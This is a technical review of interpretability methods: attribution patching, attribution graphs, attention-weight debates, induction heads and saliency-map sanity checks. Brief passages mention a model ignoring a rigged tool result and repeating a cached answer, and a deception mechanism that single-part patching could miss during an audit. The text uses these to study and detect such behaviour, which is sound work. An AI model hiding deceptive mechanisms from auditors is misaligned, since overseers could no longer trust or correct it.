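They called this edge attribution patching (EAP) and kept the connections with the largest absolute scores. They compared it mainly with ACDC, which removes connections one by one using real patching. They tested the methods on three tasks for which people had already worked out a circuit by hand. EAP recovered the known circuit best on two tasks, and ACDC with a different output measure did best on the third.

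This result is strange because EAP is supposed to approximate, with less compute, the patching that ACDC performs. It was also a poor approximation in a small model that completes Python documentation, where EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects and overstated those effects about twofold.

The test may be part of the explanation, because it measures agreement with circuits people had already found, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. Comparing heatmaps with regions that radiologists have outlined has the same weakness, since both tests give higher scores to plausible results.

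Hanna and colleagues therefore tested each circuit by running the model with the activations on the circuit's connections kept and all the others overwritten with activations from the contrasting prompt. A circuit scored 1 if the model still did the task as well as before, and 0 if the model behaved as it did on the contrasting prompt. They wanted circuits with 1% to 2% of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections.

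EAP did badly on some tasks. One was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". The model needs the connection from the input to its first MLP (a multilayer perceptron, the block of neurons that follows attention in each layer) to do this. EAP scored this connection too low, and its circuits with fewer than 1,000 connections failed completely.

Hanna and colleagues traced such failures to zero gradients and borrowed the remedy from integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

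score of u → v = (change in the output of u) · (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ (gradient with respect to the input of v at blend k)

The blends mix the two prompts' embeddings, and m = 5 was enough. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. When the model had to name a capital's country, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every circuit size. But on the John and Mary task, both methods levelled off near 0.6 with the usual output measure, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

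EAP-IG was better than EAP mainly at picking out the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a small circuit. Its scores also correlated more strongly with real patching effects, but its errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the connections was worse.

### Comparisons on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, ran these methods on more tasks and larger models. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measured how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's. A score of 0 is perfect. These are some of the results:

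| Method | John and Mary task, GPT-2 Small | John and Mary task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too expensive |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole parts | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

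EAP-IG did best on average, although plain EAP did slightly better in two of these four columns. Scoring whole parts did much worse, probably because each included part brings in all of its outgoing connections, which makes the circuit large.

Surprisingly, real patching came far behind its own approximations on Qwen. It did even worse on a small model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit, where random scores were better at ranking the true connections above the others. This may be partly because they used fewer examples for real patching, which is very slow. They also point out that real patching tests each connection alone, and the separate effects may not predict what happens when thousands of connections are removed together. A gradient method can therefore match real patching closely and still not find the best circuit.

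*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a contest built on the benchmark produced better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out parts whose contribution was unstable. Some of the remaining error is therefore probably noise.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which uses another tool from the saliency literature, layer-wise relevance propagation. That tool starts with the output and passes shares of it back through the network, using a separate rule for each type of layer. Relevance patching keeps Nanda's formula but replaces the gradient with the coefficients that these rules produce. The rules treat attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. Where the model multiplies two quantities, each gets half the credit. In the earlier example of the $6 in pay, the hours and the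 wage would each get $3 of credit instead of $6.

On 100 pairs of prompts from the John and Mary task, relevance patching matched real patching better than attribution patching did across eight models. It improved most on the residual stream and the MLP outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. In a separate test on a small model, relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

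One templated task is a narrow basis for a general claim. Like guided backpropagation, relevance patching alters the backward pass, so its coefficients are not true gradients and may depend on how the network is built. This would be a serious problem for a saliency map, since nobody could tell whether the altered signal still described the model. Here, the estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects of real interventions, which is direct evidence that the signal does describe the model for the parts and prompts that the researchers tested.

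### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs take the idea of holding things constant furthest. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain a model's response to one prompt by building a substitute model in which the effects between internal parts really are linear.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs. Like an SAE, it uses a large set of latents, only a few of which are active at once. For the prompt in question, they then add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output. Finally, they freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. Only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition now connect one latent to the next:

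effect of latent s on latent t = activation of s × fixed weight from s to t

This is again gradient times input, but the function is linear, so the attribution is exact. Nothing between the two latents can saturate and distort the effect.

The graph shows these effects as arrows. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library, computes the direct effect of every active latent, input token and correction on every other latent and on the output logits. The full graph is too large to read, so a pruning step removes whatever contributes little to the output, and researchers label and group the latents that remain. According to Anthropic, the library was developed by Mateusz Piotrowski and Michael Hanna, who was also first author of the paper on EAP-IG, one of the earlier gradient methods.

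The best-known example comes from a companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) examines it in detail. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, latents for Texas became active on the way to the answer, "Austin", which suggested that the model first worked out the state and then its capital. To check this, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas latents with latents for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

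The check is convincing because the answer came from Claude itself. If the substitute had misrepresented Claude's computation, the swap would probably have failed. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the latents still belong to the transcoder. Researchers train the transcoder to match the outputs of Claude's MLPs, and different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

The most serious limit comes from freezing attention. A graph built this way can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to one token rather than another. In the John and Mary example, much of the model's computation goes into making certain heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John". The graph would show information flowing from "Mary" to the output but omit how the model selected that name. Queries and keys were also among the important parts that plain attribution patching missed in Pythia. Attribution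 patching at least gives them a score, which the repair can correct, whereas a graph with frozen attention omits their effects entirely.

The graphs also don't explain the corrections for the transcoder's errors, and they make it hard to see the role of a latent that works by preventing some other output. Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also takes a lot of human work, which Šekrst and Geld see as the main reason researchers want faster methods.

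One of these is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. It trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. In one case, a model ignored the result of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. According to the English description, it was using a cached answer, and researchers confirmed this with attribution graphs. Attribution graphs, the slower method, have thus become a check on a faster one, although researchers still need to check the graphs with an intervention.

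### What real interventions settle

Critics of saliency maps objected that no one had an independent record of the model's reasoning to compare the maps with. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate something narrower, the change in the output when a particular activation is replaced. Researchers can measure this change directly by making the replacement, so they need the gradient only to decide which experiments to run first. Nanda presented the method as a source of hypotheses for more rigorous tests.

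False positives can be corrected when the method is used this way, because Kramár and colleagues actually patch the highest-scoring parts and discard any that turn out not to matter. Missed parts are harder to catch, since parts that score near zero are never patched individually. The researchers therefore patch random subsets of all the remaining parts and calculate, with a chosen level of confidence, an upper bound on the largest missed effect. No saliency map came with a comparable guarantee. In one test where the estimate had missed an important part, the bound settled fairly early at the size of that part's effect.

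The guarantee covers single parts on the chosen prompts. Nanda gives the example of two parts that can each do the job alone. Disabling either one changes nothing, so both score zero under real patching and about zero under an accurate estimate of it. An auditor who wants to show that a model contains no mechanism for deception could check every score this way and still miss a mechanism that has a backup. Kramár and colleagues say researchers may skip the checks when missed parts and false alarms are not a concern, but an auditor cannot skip them.

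Interventions are also weaker evidence of what a part represents than of how much it matters. In another test of natural language autoencoders, a description of a model's activation included the statement that even numbers were rewarded. When researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" and converted the edit back into a change in the activation, the model's choices changed. They took this as evidence that the description had revealed a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model would have responded the same way if the activation held a copy of the task instructions, or just a tendency towards certain outputs.

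## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

Many researchers treated attention weights as an explanation that came free with the model. The model computes them on every run, so nobody has to choose a baseline input or run a backward pass to get them. In the form of attention that current language models use, a head computes match scores sⱼ from the query q and each token's key kⱼ, and softmax turns them into weights αⱼ:

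sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here d is the length of the query. Each token also has a value vⱼ, a list of numbers holding the information to pass on, and the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Attention weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so they look like percentages of importance. If a model rates a film review as negative and the word "waste" has the largest weight, a reader would naturally conclude that "waste" was the reason.

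Each token contributes its attention weight times its value to the output, so the weights alone can mislead. Suppose a text consists of the word "awful" and a full stop. The full stop has a weight of 0.9, and at full weight its value would add 0.1 to the logit for "negative". "Awful" has a weight of 0.1, and at full weight its value would add 5. The full stop then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and "awful" contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. About 85% of the total comes from "awful", yet a heatmap of the weights would show the full stop as nine times as important.

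### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the common assumption that attention weights explain a model's output, using models typical of the time. A bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network, read the text word by word in both directions and produced a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer averaged the hidden states, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge notes and answering questions about a passage.

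Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention ranked words in the same order as two other measures of importance: the gradient, and the change in the output after deleting one word (leave-one-out). They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Average agreement with attention ranged across the tasks from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out. On nearly every task, leave-one-out agreed considerably better with gradients than with attention.

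Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth, and a long text contains many unimportant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out too. Another comparison suggests the LSTM is the cause. When they replaced it with a layer that processed each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. An LSTM's hidden state for one word can contain information from every other word, so a large weight on the position of "was" may pick up evidence from "waste".

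They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though a single word had originally received most of the attention.

Finally, they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights on a scale from 0 (identical weights) to about 0.69 (weights on entirely different words). Many texts had adversarial weights near the top of this scale. In one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and the adversarial one highlighted "was", while the model's output stayed at 0.01.

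Discharge notes for patients with diabetes were an exception, in that changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in each note revealed the diagnosis. Attention may therefore be more reliable when the evidence is concentrated in a few words than when it is spread over a whole text.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested a more modest claim, that the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance. It did not test how those states relate to the original words. The models sorted online questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews. Setting the largest weight to zero, and rescaling the others to add up to 1, usually affected the output more than doing the same to a random weight. But removing the largest weight did not change the model's decision in the vast majority of cases.

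Serrano and Smith then removed hidden states one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the model's decision changed. Ranking the states by the gradient with respect to their attention weights often changed the decision after fewer removals. In every model with an LSTM-like or convolutional encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without an encoder, which don't mix information between words before attention is applied, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, a milder claim than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

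### The reply, and four more tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. In a trained model, the attention layer computes the weights from the hidden states, and training adjusts both together. Jain and Wallace bypassed this process and chose the weights freely, separately for each text, so no actual model had produced them.

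The search could also vary the weights in many ways. An average review in IMDb, a collection of film reviews, has 179 words and therefore 179 weights, but the prediction depends on a single number. The weights must add up to 1 and leave that number unchanged, and these two conditions still let them vary in 177 directions. It is therefore unsurprising that the search found alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention might provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

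Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first gave every word the same weight to find out whether the tasks required attention at all. The models' F1 score, which missed cases and false alarms both lower from a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. It fell by less than 0.01 on two news tasks and on SST, a set of short sentences expressing opinions. Shuffling the weights on the news tasks could therefore hardly have changed the predictions, so the shuffling results on those tasks were not evidence against attention, and they dropped both tasks.

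Next, they retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights stayed similar on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less impressive.

For the third test, they trained a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours and had to combine the words using weights supplied from outside. If the LSTM's attention weights identify informative words, they should help this network too. The fourth test was to train a whole adversarial model, whose attention layer had to produce the alternative weights for every text by itself. Training minimised

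difference in output − λ × difference in attention weights

where both differences are from the original model, and a larger λ pushes the weights further away. They then passed the adversarial model's weights to the simpler network. Its F1 scores were as follows:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
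| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. On SST and IMDb, the adversarial weights were worse than weighting every word equally.

But on IMDb, the adversarial model behind the 0.700 in the table scored 0.905 when it used its own weights, compared with 0.902 for the original model. Its weights differed from the original's by 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. On the diabetes task, a difference of 0.646 came with a drop in score from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easily the weights can change, but that very different weights can support the same predictions on some tasks.

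The IMDb result also shows a limit of the third test. Weights that are useless to a network reading isolated words can work well in an LSTM, presumably because the LSTM has already carried the evidence to the positions that get the weight. The test measures whether attention finds informative words, not whether the original model depended on them.

### Two meanings of "explanation"

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted explanations to be faithful, meaning that they identify the words responsible for a prediction. They argued that if two very different heatmaps go with the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that other researchers use "explanation" for any plausible account of a decision, faithful or not. Under that definition, a second heatmap is no objection to the first. Evaluating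 the heatmaps would instead require asking people whether they help, which Jain and Wallace had not done.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that alternative weights matter for the stricter sense of explanation, and that their own results should make anyone looking for one true explanation in attention more cautious. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and neither showed that attention weights explain a model in the stricter sense.

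A later paper supports a narrower use of the weights. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much each hidden state reveals about the model's output. In bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention, an older way of computing the match scores, the states with the highest weights tended to be the most informative. This pattern was weaker with scaled dot-product attention, the version given at the start of this section. When several weights were nearly equal, their order was little guide to which state was more informative. Like Serrano and Smith, they studied hidden states, so a high weight on one word's state could still reflect information from a different word.

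### Repairs for transformers

Current language models are transformers, which have many layers, each with many attention heads. Researchers tried to correct the attention weights for two problems exposed in the earlier debate: the weights ignore the size of the values, and information mixes between positions.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, dealt with the values. They multiplied each weight by the length of the vector that the head would add for that token:

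contribution of token j = ‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

where xⱼ is the token's activation and f is the transformation that the head applies before adding it to the output. For the full stop and "awful", this gives 0.09 and 0.5.

The correction overturned an earlier finding about BERT, a language model from Google. Many of its heads put large weights on commas, full stops and a special token that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors for these tokens were short enough to cancel most of the effect of the large weights. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. It also explains why other researchers found that changing those weights barely affected BERT's predictions.

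They also used a German–English translation model to match words in the two languages. In the best layer, using vector lengths instead of weights alone reduced the error rate, measured against human matches, from 29.8% to 25.0%. This is a test of plausibility, though a fairly strict one. Vector length is also an imperfect measure of importance, because later layers may ignore the direction of a long vector, or two long vectors may cancel each other out.

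Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tackled the mixing. Their method, attention rollout, follows the weights back through all the layers to the original tokens. Because the residual stream also keeps what was already at each position, they count half of the information as staying in place:

A = ½ (attention weights) + ½ (identity matrix)

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

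In a two-layer example with the tokens "not" and "good", the position of "good" gives a weight of 0.6 to "not" and 0.4 to itself in each layer, while "not" attends only to itself. Rollout halves these weights and adds 0.5 to each token's weight on itself, so "good" now gives 0.3 to "not" and 0.7 to itself. Information from "not" can reach the top position of "good" by moving there in the lower layer and staying in the upper one (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), or by staying at "not" in the lower layer and moving in the upper one (1 × 0.3 = 0.3). Rollout adds the two paths and attributes 0.51 to "not". A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could pass through them, but it takes far more computation.

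In a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, the final layer's raw attention weights had a correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On DistilBERT, a pretrained model adapted to judge sentiment, all three had almost no correlation with gradients, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout improved on raw attention in a small model built for one task, but the evidence that it carries over to larger models was weak from the start. Rollout leaves out the values and the MLPs, and Abnar and Zuidema themselves urged caution because of the many simplifications.

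They also warned that rollout would favour early tokens in models that generate text, since later positions can attend to earlier ones but not vice versa. *AtMan* (2023), which introduced a rival method, tested an adapted version of rollout on such models. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for *AtMan*.

Rollout is still used, especially for image models. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to adapt it to the separate heads of vision transformers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies standard rollout to photographs of manufactured parts and notes that the map does not depend on which class the model predicts, a weakness that guided backpropagation largely shares. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) avoids overclaiming by defining "influence" as only what the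 multiplied weights encode, not how the model's activations change from layer to layer.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) takes up the same criticisms and discusses the 2019 debate directly. It splits each attention head into two circuits to work out the algorithm that a small transformer has learned. The query–key (QK) circuit determines which tokens the head attends to. The output–value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from those tokens and how this changes the output. In the example of "awful" and the full stop, the QK circuit produces the 0.9 and 0.1, and the OV circuit produces the 0.1 and 5. An attention heatmap shows only the QK circuit's result.

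In a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs, researchers can multiply out the QK and OV circuits and read a head's behaviour from its weights. Elhage and colleagues found a head that helps complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep". The OV circuit's effect depends only on the token the head attends to, so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely after either word. The head therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The attention heatmap would look sensible in all four cases, so researchers would need to examine the OV circuit to see the mistake.

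In their diagrams, Elhage and colleagues also scaled attention weights by the length of the value vectors, an approach they credited to Kobayashi and colleagues. They froze the attention weights to study the OV circuit on its own, which meant that this analysis could not explain why a head attends where it does. Attribution graphs later used the same simplification and have the same limitation.

### Induction heads

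With two layers, one head can affect where another attends. The best-known case is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again. Treating each name as one token, the model predicts "Dursley" in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about "Mrs" to the position of "Dursley", which now carries a record of the token before it.
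2. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the new "Mrs" matches this record, so the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Dursley" and raises its logit.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places, and their weights had the matching and copying properties that the account requires. They later found a software bug in one of their diagrams. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attended to several recent tokens, so the circuit was more complex than they first reported.

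The attention map of an induction head explains part of the model's prediction. It shows the new "Mrs" attending to "Dursley", which is why the model predicts "Dursley", but it does not show why the head attends to that name. The map of the previous-token head shows every token attending to the one before it, which looks trivial unless one knows that the induction head depends on it. Gradients may not reveal the connection either. When an induction head attends very strongly to one token, softmax saturates, and the earlier "Mrs" that made the match possible can get a gradient score near zero.

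*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined how much these heads matter in larger models. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text, which the paper measured as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) in a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed.

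The timing could have been a coincidence, so they also intervened on the models. A one-layer transformer normally can't form an induction head, because no earlier head can record the previous token. When they changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the token before it, one-layer models developed in-context learning too. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. For small models with MLPs, they considered the ablations strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggestive evidence that these heads are the main cause.

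Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and relied on correlations and examples, including attention maps. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head seemed to translate between English, French and German. At each word, it attended to the word in the earlier sentence that should come next in translation, even when the word order differed. Yet attending to the right word did not always directly raise the logit of its translation. They guessed that later layers process the head's output further, but the attention map could not show whether this happens.

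## Testing saliency maps on networks with random weights

A year before Jain and Wallace's work on attention, researchers at Google replaced a model's learned weights with random ones and checked whether its saliency maps changed. Jain and Wallace instead changed the explanation while keeping the model's prediction nearly constant.

### The reasoning and the three tests

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. If replacing the weights with random numbers leaves a saliency map unchanged, the map cannot be explaining what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this argument into a set of tests. A random-model control runs an explanation method on a network with random weights and compares the resulting map with the one from the trained network. Because the test only needs two maps that ought to differ, it can be run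 without an independent record of the model's reasoning, which nobody has.

For a model that computes a weighted sum of pixels, the gradient map is the list of weights, so changing the weights changes the map. An edge detector outlines sharp changes in an image's brightness without using the network, so its output doesn't depend on the weights.

Adebayo and colleagues destroyed the learning in three ways:

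- In cascading randomization, they replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers and drew the map, then did the same to the layer below as well, and continued until no learned weights remained.
- In layer-by-layer randomization, they randomized a single layer and left all the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depended on.
- In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. Shuffled labels have no connection with the images, so the network could only memorize them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

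The label test checks whether a map depends on the relationship between images and labels. Suppose someone trained a classifier on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its heatmaps looked just like those of a properly trained classifier, neither set could explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, for photographs and randomized its weights in 17 steps. It also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). It ran the label test only on these small networks.

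They compared maps with four measures. Two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. This correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The third measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. The fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps. Comparing real maps with random noise gave values near zero on all four.

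### Which maps changed

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, whichever layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail, and its maps hardly changed either. For one Inception v4 network, trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same network with completely random weights.

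With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The absolute values of the scores also stayed highly correlated with those from the trained network, but the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A heatmap of absolute values hides changes of sign. If randomization turned scores of +3, −2 and +1 into −3, +2 and −1, the heatmap would be unchanged, although evidence for the class would have become evidence against it, and vice versa.

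The label test gave similar results. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed considerably, and Grad-CAM maps became more broken up. Guided backpropagation maps did change in this test, but they still highlighted plausible parts of a digit for a network that had only memorized random labels. The signs in integrated gradients maps changed, but the shape of the digit stayed clear, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could conceivably mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

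Grad-CAM was judged to pass the test and guided backpropagation to fail it, but not every measure supported these verdicts. By SSIM, randomizing the weights of Inception v3 left the two methods' maps about equally similar to the originals. Later disputes were largely about which measure to use.

### Why some maps look like edge detection

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector and found some of them very similar. The maps most like the edge detector's output came from guided backpropagation and its variants, and these maps also changed least when the network's weights were randomized. A person who sees an outlined bird and the prediction "bird" will readily take the outline as the reason for the prediction, even though an edge detector would draw the same outline without the network.

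They traced part of the resemblance to convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter across the image. In a network with one such filter followed by ReLU, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions are active. In an even area such as a clear sky, this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random.

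Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained guided backpropagation more fully. Let y be a small patch of the image and wᵢ one of many random filters. The filter is active on the patch if wᵢ · y is positive. The backward pass then sends a copy of each active filter back to the patch, multiplied by the gradient Vᵢ that arrives from the layers above:

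signal returned to the patch = sum of Vᵢwᵢ over the active filters

In a random network, Vᵢ is negative as often as it is positive, so with the ordinary gradient the active filters' contributions largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative Vᵢ, so the contributions add up. The active filters are the ones that match the patch, and their average points in the direction of the patch. For example, the two-pixel patch y = (1, 0) activates filters whose first number is positive, and their second number is equally likely to be positive or negative. The average active filter is therefore a positive number followed by zero, which is a scaled copy of the patch.

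Nie and colleagues proved that, in a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image, whichever logit is being explained. In a trained network, it recovers only part of the image. The first filters respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges disappear, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The resulting map looks like an explanation because it shows the object without the background.

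Their experiments on VGG-16, a standard image network, fit this account. When they kept the trained convolutional layers but randomized the fully connected layers, which make the final decision, the guided backpropagation map was nearly the same as for the fully trained network. They also slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that it still showed a panda but the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

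*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that the problem extended to most methods that alter the backward pass, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Of the methods tested, only DeepLIFT depended properly on the later layers. Many of the others pass back only positive contributions, which means multiplying by a matrix of non-negative numbers at each layer. Suppose each layer has two units and sends 60% of a unit's score to the matching unit below and 40% to the other one. An explanation of "cat" starts as (1, 0) and an explanation of "dog" as (0, 1). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), so the two maps are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of such matrices generally converge in this way, so the last layer can change only the overall strength of the map. Other researchers had already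 used one of these versions of LRP to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

### Signs, black pixels and what people see

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, defended their method in *A Note about*, attributing the similarity to two choices in the analysis.

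Two choices raised the correlation between the maps of trained and random networks. The first was taking absolute values of the scores. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero. The second was using a black baseline. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with this baseline all those pixels score exactly zero for any network. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation so much that two otherwise unrelated sets of positive scores have a correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in both. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between absolute values dropped from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Even the remaining correlation had little to do with the network, since multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gave a correlation of 0.424. This happens because bright pixels tend to get large scores in both products.

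They also pointed out that a random network's scores add up to almost zero, because the network's output for the original label is much lower. Heatmaps usually hide this because each map is rescaled to full brightness.

Sundararajan and Taly's reply shows that integrated gradients scores depend on what the network learned, but it doesn't show the same for the heatmaps usually made from them. In the later paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported both signed and absolute correlations, and argued that properties such as the sum of the scores make no difference to how people see a heatmap. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers and that visualization needed more work. They also said they had not shown the methods to be trustworthy.

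In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) isolated the cause by computing integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input's distance from the baseline. Without the multiplication, Inception's maps soon looked random as the researchers randomized its layers, and SSIM was almost half as high. They then tried BERT, trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Its explanations changed after randomization with or without the multiplication, and the typical similarity was close to zero. Summing the scores within a word's embedding tends to cancel positive and negative values, and an embedding has no visible outline to preserve. The text experiment used only one language model and about ten examples, but it suggests that the misleading resemblance comes from multiplying by the image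 and need not affect text.

### Results that depend on the task

A map can also stay the same because of the task rather than a flaw in the method, as Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In MNIST the digit is the only object in the image, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network may highlight it too. ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object, could cause the same problem.

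One study designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. One task placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed this test on digits combined with rectangles and circles, where networks trained to identify the digit gave different maps from networks trained to identify the added shape.

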